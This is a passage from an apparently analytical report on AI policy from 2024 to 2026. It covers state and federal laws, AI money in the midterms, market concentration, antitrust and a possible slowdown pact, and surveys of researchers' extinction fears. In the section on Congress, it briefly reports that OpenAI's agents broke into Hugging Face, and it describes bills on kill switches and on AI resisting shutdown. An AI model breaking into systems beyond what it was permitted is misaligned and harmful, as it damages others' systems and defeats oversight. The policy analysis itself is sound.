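Warnings of catastrophe do not seem to have crowded out laws on present harms. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. The legislature had passed those bills in the same session as SB 1047. Other governments also dealt with present harms during these years, though some later weakened or delayed their rules.

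| Year | Rules that governments added | Rules that governments dropped, weakened or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California's dozen or more laws; Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems | – |
| 2025 | The US Take It Down Act, against intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | The EU's planned law on liability for damage by AI |
| 2026 | EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material; California's ban on firing decisions by AI alone; Connecticut's broad AI law, SB 5 | Colorado's law, which the state replaced with a weaker one; the EU's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which it postponed |

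The industry association CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

These laws show that governments can act on both kinds of danger in the same period, but not what governments would have done without the warnings. If the states would otherwise have passed 150 AI laws in 2025 instead of 131, the warnings led to fewer laws. If they would have passed 110, the warnings may have helped, perhaps by making more legislators want to work on AI. Companies that were busy fighting SB 1047 may also have had less time to fight other bills. To find out, researchers could ask legislators which bills they dropped to work on catastrophic risk, or compare committees that held many hearings on it with similar committees that held few.

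The rules that governments weakened are better evidence, because it is possible to see who wanted them weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and that the state rewrote it before any court ruled. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed important testing requirements. The EU delayed its high-risk rules as part of a campaign to simplify regulation for business. Complaints about cost and competitiveness explain these changes better than distraction by warnings of extinction does.

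Still, the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk took effect on time in August 2025, while its rules for high-risk uses, such as automated decisions about jobs, were delayed. The warnings may have helped protect the systemic-risk duties from delay. Another likely reason is that the high-risk rules affect far more companies and so have more opponents.

### Why Washington turned against regulation

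AI Now gives a critical account of how the politics changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", and existential risk became a leading concern in government. AI Now says such concerns "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" from corporate control of AI. But within fifteen months of Altman's testimony, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, and AI Now thinks the fight over that bill "opened the floodgates" for people to present regulation as the enemy of innovation.

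Donald Trump repealed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025. His administration described foreign rules as an attack on American companies and said that regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. It also dismissed Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had been active against technology companies.

The warnings may have provoked some of this. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". AI Now reports that Republicans began to target groups that supported bills like SB 1047, and cites Senator Ted Cruz's investigation of an AI non-profit.

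But a reaction against the warnings would have targeted mainly rules on catastrophic risk, and the federal effort against state AI laws was much broader. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on almost all state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws, and it used Colorado's law on discrimination as its example rather than SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk.

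The idea of a national AI race also predates Trump's second term. AI Now notes that in October 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for investment in AI to keep ahead of China, and that Biden's government had recast a programme for sharing computing power with researchers as a way to compete. The people warning of catastrophe seem to have lost an argument that would have taken place without their warnings. SB 1047 probably led opponents of regulation to organise better, but they had other reasons to fight.

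They lost in the Senate, which removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Tran attributes the defeat to an unlikely coalition that included the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, who called the moratorium a gift to Silicon Valley. People who feared extinction and people who worried about children or artists shared an interest in preserving state laws.

### What reaches legislators and regulators

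Few researchers have studied how warnings affect the people who write rules. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a non-profit organisation to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others did neither. Legislators followed links in the story emails about as often as in the expert information emails, even though AI is a technical subject.

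A vivid warning might therefore be as effective as a careful report at getting a legislator's attention. But the experiment predates ChatGPT and did not test warnings of extinction, and legislators who open a link may not go on to vote for a bill.

Regulators receive much of their information through public comments. When a US agency considers a rule, it usually has to invite comments from anyone. Critics of the AI industry worry that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using 40 requests for comment about AI from ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments, removed very short submissions and mass mailings, and used language models to find every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

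| Who wrote the comment | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. About half of businesses' comments cited something from their own organisation, but this was not reliably different from other groups. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and nine universities, made about 55% of all self-citations.

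Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies use superior information to capture agencies. They also note that companies often ask for "evidence-based" policy but supply less evidence than others do.

Citation counts don't show which comments the agencies followed. A short comment from OpenAI may influence agencies more than a university's long one, because only OpenAI knows how its unreleased models behave. Companies can also speak to officials in private. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited more laws and government documents, so a company might leave the detailed argument to its association. Tran and colleagues did not record which comments warned of catastrophe, so their work tests one route to regulatory capture rather than the effect of the warnings.

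### AI money on both sides of the midterms

In the 2026 US midterm elections, people from the AI industry funded campaigns for and against regulation. They gave much of the money to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Dario Amodei and other people concerned about AI safety supported Public First, which wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic also gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

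| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the article was published. The group's better record is not good evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

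The most expensive fight was over Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, or 42% of their primary spending. Leading the Future had shown that politicians who write AI safety laws could face wealthy opposition. But its win also mobilised its opponents. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million. By late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

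Public First's results count against the distraction hypothesis. The candidates it helped elect included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. Donors worried about catastrophe therefore helped send Rutinel to Congress, although he was known for a law on present harms.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and many of them had campaigned against the technology industry. Warnings of extinction were only part of that campaign. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) focuses mostly on anger over data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so it cannot show how many voters were worried about human extinction rather than their electricity bills.

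Some candidates combined the two subjects. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own AI could cause human extinction. He used the warnings as evidence against the people who gave them. If other politicians do the same, executives' warnings could lead to laws the executives never asked for.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

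AI policy has not followed party lines closely. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after Democratic members of Congress criticised it, and Republican senators helped defeat the moratorium on state laws. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Campaign money may be starting to change this. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. Democrats won while attacking such donors. Each party could come to see its position on AI as part of its identity, even though voters in both want people to keep control of the technology.

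Legislators from both parties are still working together on AI. In November, a group of House members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by two Democrats and a Republican (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The caucus already has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write AI bills and investigate AI failures.

### What Congress is considering

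The warnings are easy to recognise in the bills now before Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes many of these bills.

| Proposal | Main concern | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
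| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic incidents | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down; let the homeland security secretary order it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Let victims sue the developers and operators |
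| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Energy costs and permits | Protect households from some of the cost of supplying data centres |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Jobs | Study ways to help workers as AI changes the labour market |

The proposed ban's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems and keep running when a person tries to switch the system off. If any one of these were enough, the ban could cover AI that already exists, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The ban would cover far less if a system had to meet every condition.

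The bill on energy costs has gone further than the others. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, so concern about catastrophe has not stopped senators from taking up a more ordinary problem.

The FRONTIER Act matters most for the distraction hypothesis because it could stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. In June they had published a draft that would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

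A federal law on catastrophe could in principle void rules on present harms. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this, because it preserves general laws, protections for children and state rules for companies that use AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, supports a similar division, in which Congress deals with catastrophic risks and the states deal with deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. But he opposes the three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

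After the election, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her new version would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its own successors. AI company employees had warned about such systems in July, and Amodei repeated the warning in the autumn, so this addition is probably the clearest recent sign of a warning influencing a bill. The summer's incidents may also have influenced Trahan.

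Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She would still need other Republicans, because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate and Democrats will hold 56 seats. Overriding a veto by Trump would require two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

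## Whether the resulting rules concentrate the AI market

Any law that Congress passes will apply to a market that a few very large companies already lead. How concentrated it is depends on whether one measures capital, computing power, revenue or model quality.

### How concentrated the market already is

Venture capital is highly concentrated. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and Elon Musk's xAI $20 billion, according to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026). Their combined $172.6 billion was 52% of all venture capital that quarter ($330.9 billion) and about 84% of the money in the ten largest venture capital deals (more than $206 billion).

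The 84% figure is not the three companies' share of the AI market. The ten deals included Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Google and Meta are missing because they can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses.

A single quarter can also be unusual. In the second quarter, the ten largest deals totaled $105 billion, of which Anthropic raised $65 billion (KPMG, 2026). The next largest deals went to Prometheus, an American AI start-up ($12 billion), and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models ($7.4 billion). Most of the money again went to very few companies, though not all the same ones.

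Computing power is harder to assign to a company, because some developers own data centres and others rent them. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Amazon and from Google, which is also a competitor. The cost of training gives a rough idea of how many companies can afford to compete. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates of $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also quotes a 2024 forecast of about $1 billion for that year's models and $10 billion for the next generation.

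Market shares are usually based on revenue, but Google offers much of its AI as part of its search engine, cloud services and office software. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of these products' revenue comes from AI.

Model quality is the least concentrated of the four. The R Street Institute points to five or six companies that have held the lead, and to newcomers that have matched or beaten the leading firms' models. Its example of a recent challenger is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. The American Conservative says open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

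Changes of leadership are good evidence of rivalry, but weaker evidence that new companies can enter. A market split equally among five companies would have an HHI of 2,000, and one split among six would have 1,667, however often the companies overtook one another. American merger regulators set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500 in 2010 and lowered it to 1,800 in 2023. DeepSeek's $7.4 billion also suggests that a company may need a lot of capital to keep up, even if it gives its models away.

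### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

Suppose a law makes every AI company, whatever its size, spend $10 million a year on auditors, lawyers and safety staff. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
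| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $60 billion | 0.017% | 0.017% |

The exemption frees the smallest company from a cost that might have ruined it, but it also creates a sudden jump in costs at the threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $500 million must pay $10 million more. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million of revenue to recover that cost. It might hold back its growth, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies, which would make the market more concentrated. Legislators could reduce this jump by phasing in the duties. California's SB 53, which also has a $500 million threshold, partly does this by giving smaller frontier developers lighter duties.

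The $10 million figure is invented, and most published figures for real laws are forecasts. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and another that compliance could account for up to 17% of a system's total expense. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The paper argues that developers should automate compliance, and high cost estimates strengthen that argument.

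These two estimates imply different effects on competition. A €400,000 bill is trivial for OpenAI but serious for a company with five employees. A 17% cost would burden large and small companies in the same proportion, unless the percentage were higher for cheaper systems.

Embedded evaluators could cost far more. If The American Conservative is right that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, the cost would be $200 million a year. That is 0.33% of revenue for a company with $60 billion in annual revenue and 40% for one with $500 million. A smaller company would probably need fewer evaluators, so the real gap should be narrower.

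### How many companies the market can hold

A simple economic model shows how a fixed cost affects entry. Suppose n identical companies sell the same product at a price

P = a − Q

where Q is the total amount they sell and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Each company pays a fixed cost F, plus c for each unit it makes. If it sells q units, its profit is

(a − Q − c)q − F

Selling one more unit earns the company the margin a − Q − c, but also lowers the price of the q units it already sells. The company stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, at a − Q − c = q. Since the companies are identical, Q = nq, and therefore

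q = (a − c)/(n + 1)

The margin on each unit is also q, so each company's profit is q² − F. New companies enter as long as they can make a profit, and they stop when q² = F. Putting the two results together gives the number of companies:

n = (a − c)/√F − 1

If a − c = 100 and F = 100, the market holds 100/10 − 1 = 9 companies. The table shows what happens when a rule raises the fixed cost. Its last column gives the training cost at which the hypothetical $10 million rule would cause that rise, assuming each company trains one model a year and has no other fixed costs.

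| Rise in fixed cost | Number of companies | Price above unit cost | Training cost at which $10 million causes this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | – |
| 1% | 8.95 | 10.05 | $1 billion |
| 21% | 8.09 | 11 | About $48 million |
| 476% | 3.17 | 24 | $2.1 million (GPT-3) |

The number of companies falls slowly as the fixed cost rises, because the formula uses the square root of that cost. When training costs $1 billion, a rule that adds $10 million hardly changes the number. This is consistent with what the expert told Wei and colleagues, that regulatory barriers were irrelevant at that price. But a $200 million bill for evaluators would raise the fixed cost by 20% and reduce the number of companies to about 8.1.

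The same $10 million would severely damage a market of small developers whose models cost as much as GPT-3 did. A compute threshold therefore protects competition only if it is high enough to exempt such developers.

In the example, nine companies exactly break even. A market can't hold 8.95 companies, so even a 1% rise in costs would drive one out. The remaining eight would then earn enough to survive a rise of up to 23%. A small cost therefore changes the number of companies only if the weakest one is already close to failing.

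The model leaves out the cost of waiting for approval, which may be higher for an entrant than the cost of any audit. If a newcomer has borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest to train its first AI system, and officials take 90 days to approve the release, the interest alone comes to about $25 million. An established company can keep selling its previous system while it waits.

The model also assumes that a rule does not raise demand. If independent testing made customers trust AI more, they might pay more for it. A 5% rise in a − c would offset a rise of about 10% in the fixed cost, and the market would still support nine companies.

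In this model, nine companies are not necessarily better than eight, because each company pays the fixed cost again, and an extra one can waste more than customers gain from lower prices. With these numbers, the combined gain to buyers and sellers is greatest with between three and four companies. But the model treats all the products as the same, and it leaves out the value of new ideas and of having several developers so that none can dictate terms to a government.

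### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Customers may also change suppliers when a new law takes effect, and the model does not account for this. The best evidence comes from privacy law. The EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data, on 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting and visitor statistics.

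The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that recorded each site's suppliers. The visits appeared to come from a user in France. One week after enforcement began, the websites had 15% fewer links to suppliers. The HHI had risen from 146 to 171, or about 17%.

| Type of supplier | Change in HHI after one week | Change in HHI by the end of 2018 |
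|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Visitor statistics | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |

Google and Facebook account for the rise. Without them, the HHI would have fallen by 6%. Both companies lost customers, but their rivals lost more. The share of the websites using Google Analytics, for instance, fell from 78% to 72%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

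Some economists had expected large companies to gain because users would more readily consent to share data with companies they knew. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this, because concentration rose by the same 25 points on websites with and without a known consent tool. The websites themselves were choosing the large suppliers, perhaps for their quality or because they looked legally safer.

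An AI law could similarly push customers toward well-known developers. A hospital worried about liability, for example, might buy from a well-known developer that has passed an official test. Exempting small companies would not prevent this and could make it worse, because they would have no test result to show. Small developers might do better if they could take the test voluntarily at public expense.

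By the end of 2018, concentration had returned almost to its earlier level, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same pattern. Measuring only the first week would have greatly overstated the lasting effect.

Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later figures, because website technology was growing anyway and they had no good comparison group. Enforcement was weak too: regulators did not fine companies in this industry until the end of 2020. Stricter enforcement might have made the effect last. The GDPR applied to companies of every size, while most of the new AI laws focus on the largest developers. So the study is better evidence of how customers react to legal risk than of how much an AI law would change the market.

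### Which kinds of rule burden whom

Laws also differ in how they burden companies. Some rules cost money, some take time, and a limit on open-weight models can eliminate a company's entire business model.

| Type of rule | What it costs a company | Who bears the heaviest burden | Likely effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time | Small companies, unless they are exempt | Small |
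| Audits | Fees and waiting | Newcomers training their first large model | Moderate, and larger if there are few auditors |
| Liability | Damages and insurance | Companies with enough money to be worth suing | May favour small companies |
| Licensing | Waiting, with a risk of refusal | Newcomers with no older model to sell | Potentially large |
| Limits on open weights | The freedom to give models away | Open developers and the companies that build on their models | Removes a cheap alternative |
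| Coordinated slowdown | Later products | Depends on whom it binds | Could go either way |

Liability can favour small companies because they have less to lose from a disaster, so they may take more risks and charge lower prices. A large company could gain the same advantage by moving dangerous work into a small subsidiary. Compulsory insurance would remove this advantage, but insurers might charge newcomers more because they have no safety record.

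The effect of audits and licences on competition depends heavily on who does the testing. An evaluator close to one developer could harm that developer's rivals by testing them slowly or asking them for more evidence, and neither would appear in an estimate of compliance costs. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that Anthropic, its founders and its investors directly control the institutions that would oversee the industry, which overstates the known ties.

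The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares limits on open models to a drug market in which the makers of patented medicines write the approval rules for cheap generic copies. A generic manufacturer has to show that its product matches the approved drug, but does not have to repeat all the original trials. A law could similarly let a company that adapts a tested open model test only the changes. Because a small change can remove a model's safeguards, the shorter test would have to check that they are still in place.

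A ban on releasing powerful open models might barely change a revenue-based HHI, even though customers would lose their cheapest option and the remaining companies could raise prices.

### Whether a slowdown would freeze the ranking

Opinion writers often say that a coordinated slowdown would benefit the leading AI companies. Townhall, a conservative site, points out that Amodei, Altman and Musk want everyone to slow down, not only themselves. It predicts that a general slowdown combined with audits and federal approvals would entrench the companies already in the lead.

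Whether rules that slow AI development concentrate the market depends on which developers they slow. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its closest follower. If an agreement halves everyone's speed, the ranking stays the same, but the follower needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present position. If the agreement halves only the leader's speed, the follower catches up after twelve months.

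A ceiling on capability, such as the limit Altman and Brockman proposed on how far AI may surpass people, would stop the leading developer first. Its competitors could keep advancing until they reached the same ceiling, so they would all catch up if the ceiling stayed in place long enough.

A slowdown could also make it cheaper to compete. If companies trained fewer expensive AI models and their fixed costs fell by 19%, then in the entry model the market would support about ten companies instead of nine. The leaders would save money too, which may be one reason they want an agreement.

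Companies outside the agreement would gain most from it. An American pact would not slow DeepSeek, and Chinese open-weight models could take customers from every company that had signed. The signatories would then have a strong reason to also ask for limits on open models. Those limits could force some trailing companies out of the market, even though the slowdown had at first helped them.

### Why companies want an antitrust waiver

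The main legal obstacle to a coordinated slowdown is the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law prohibiting agreements that restrain trade. Some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, are automatically illegal. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", asking whether they harm competition more than they help it.

Safety fits awkwardly into that test. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An agreement to slow AI because the race is unsafe might fail for the same reason. Felstead (2026) raised this legal problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic's research institute suggested a coordinated pause.

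An antitrust waiver, or exemption, would protect companies from prosecution for an agreement of this kind. Its scope is in dispute. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for work on safety standards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Companies can share a method for testing models and still compete freely, but an agreement on when to release them would restrict competition.

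Officials from both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI safety collaboration. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

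Companies have other ways to get legal certainty. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to object. Stanley Woodward, who now runs its antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. Regulators could also publish general guidance, as they did in 2014, when they told companies that sharing technical information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law. That guidance did not cover prices, output or business plans, so it offers little help with an agreement on the pace of progress.

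For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred that the government regulate AI companies in advance, because the leading developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber, which represents businesses, published the answers without names, so readers cannot check whether any of the experts have worked for AI companies.

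Specialists who spoke publicly disagreed more sharply, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and is therefore good for competition. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about a slowdown. He thinks that if they had proposed common safety procedures, delayed releases would have been only a side effect.

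Clubic also cites a European case in which cooperation on a public good went wrong. A group of carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them any better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could do the same with safety by agreeing not to exceed a minimum standard.

The public calls for a slowdown have already led to a lawsuit. In September four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, of illegally agreeing to slow development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their case from the companies' public statements. Amodei had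 written that coordinating the pace of development would need a waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything.

A company can avoid the problem by slowing down alone, but it may lose customers to rivals that do not slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately pointed to their own decisions to hold back models.

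A law that sets the pace for everyone would solve both problems, because it would not depend on a private agreement and would bind companies that would not join one. Amodei wrote in September that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective method. A law would also be easier to challenge than a private pact, because legislators would have to debate it in public and companies outside the leading group could ask for changes.

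### Whether warnings attract investment

The timing of the largest deals is some evidence against Kinzinger's view that frightening predictions draw in investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $95.6 billion in the first half of 2026, before the warnings of July and September. Investors may have been responding to earlier warnings, but they also had more ordinary reasons to invest. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market after two profitable quarters and was claiming that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

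Companies can also raise billions without predicting disaster. Waymo raised $16 billion on the promise of driverless cars, and DeepSeek is known for cheap open models rather than warnings about extinction.

Investors might also value caution itself. In Clubic's article, Bergmayer suggests that AI companies may be careful before a stock market listing because they are unsure the financial markets will support them. A promise to slow down could reassure a pension fund that fears lawsuits or a public backlash. The company would then benefit from looking responsible, and the promise would matter more than the warning it came with.

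Even if warnings attract money, the effect on concentration is uncertain. In the entry model, if higher expectations of AI raise a − c by 10%, the market has room for a tenth company. The newcomer Prometheus may have benefited from such expectations, whatever caused them. But the money also pays for larger training runs. If the extra spending raised each company's fixed costs by 44%, the market would have room for only about eight companies, even with the higher demand.

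## Whether those who warn of catastrophe mean it

Investors might reward a warning even if the person who gave it believed none of it. Some critics suspect AI executives of exactly that, while defenders point to people who gave the same warnings years ago or gave up money to give them. The argument mixes four questions:

- Do the speakers believe that AI could cause a catastrophe?
- Do they gain from saying so?
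- Do they act as if they believed it?
- Is it true?

Whether someone is sincere, whether they have something to gain, and whether they are right are separate questions. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. He has something to gain from a calm public, but he may still be right. Similarly, a campaigner with nothing to gain may sincerely fear a danger that doesn't exist.

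### The case for sincerity

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers three suspicions about the companies' warnings: that they advertise AI, distract from present harms or prepare the way for regulatory capture. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons:

- Experts with no ties to big AI companies are just as concerned as those with ties.
- The heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.
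- Such a plot would be very stupid.

The last reason has some force, because fear can bring stricter laws and companies can sell AI without frightening people. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving soon. But managers sometimes adopt foolish plans, so the risk that warnings pose to a company's business cannot show that its managers believe them.

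Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure. A company that used fear as marketing would presumably encourage such talk, though it might prefer to issue warnings itself, in words it chose.

### What the survey of AI researchers can show

For his first reason, Alexander relies mainly on a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Over half of the 1,580 researchers in it saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

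According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and removed people it had invited by mistake. Of the remainder, 1,489 answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of extinction or disempowerment. Their average estimate was 18.2%, and 51% gave at least 10%.

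About 90% of the researchers did not reply, and they may have been less worried. If everyone who didn't answer would have given less than 10%, the 51% who gave at least 10% would be about 760 people out of nearly 20,000, or less than 4%. Nobody has evidence for anything so extreme, but a self-selected group can differ greatly from a wider one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before it started. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

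In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains how her team tried to avoid this problem, drawing mostly on the 2023 survey. The team wrote to every author it could find, rather than letting people pass the survey around. It paid participants, and its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction.

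People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is Grace's best evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 2023 result. The check is less certain for the newer survey, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

The AI Impacts survey is strong evidence that people outside the leading companies worry about AI, but poor evidence that they worry as much as those companies' employees do. AI Impacts thinks these employees were probably under-represented, because the companies now publish less in the venues it used to find participants.

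The researchers don't all want what the company heads want, either. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. More were seriously concerned about false information such as deepfakes (83%) than about powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%). Portfolio reports that in a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question.

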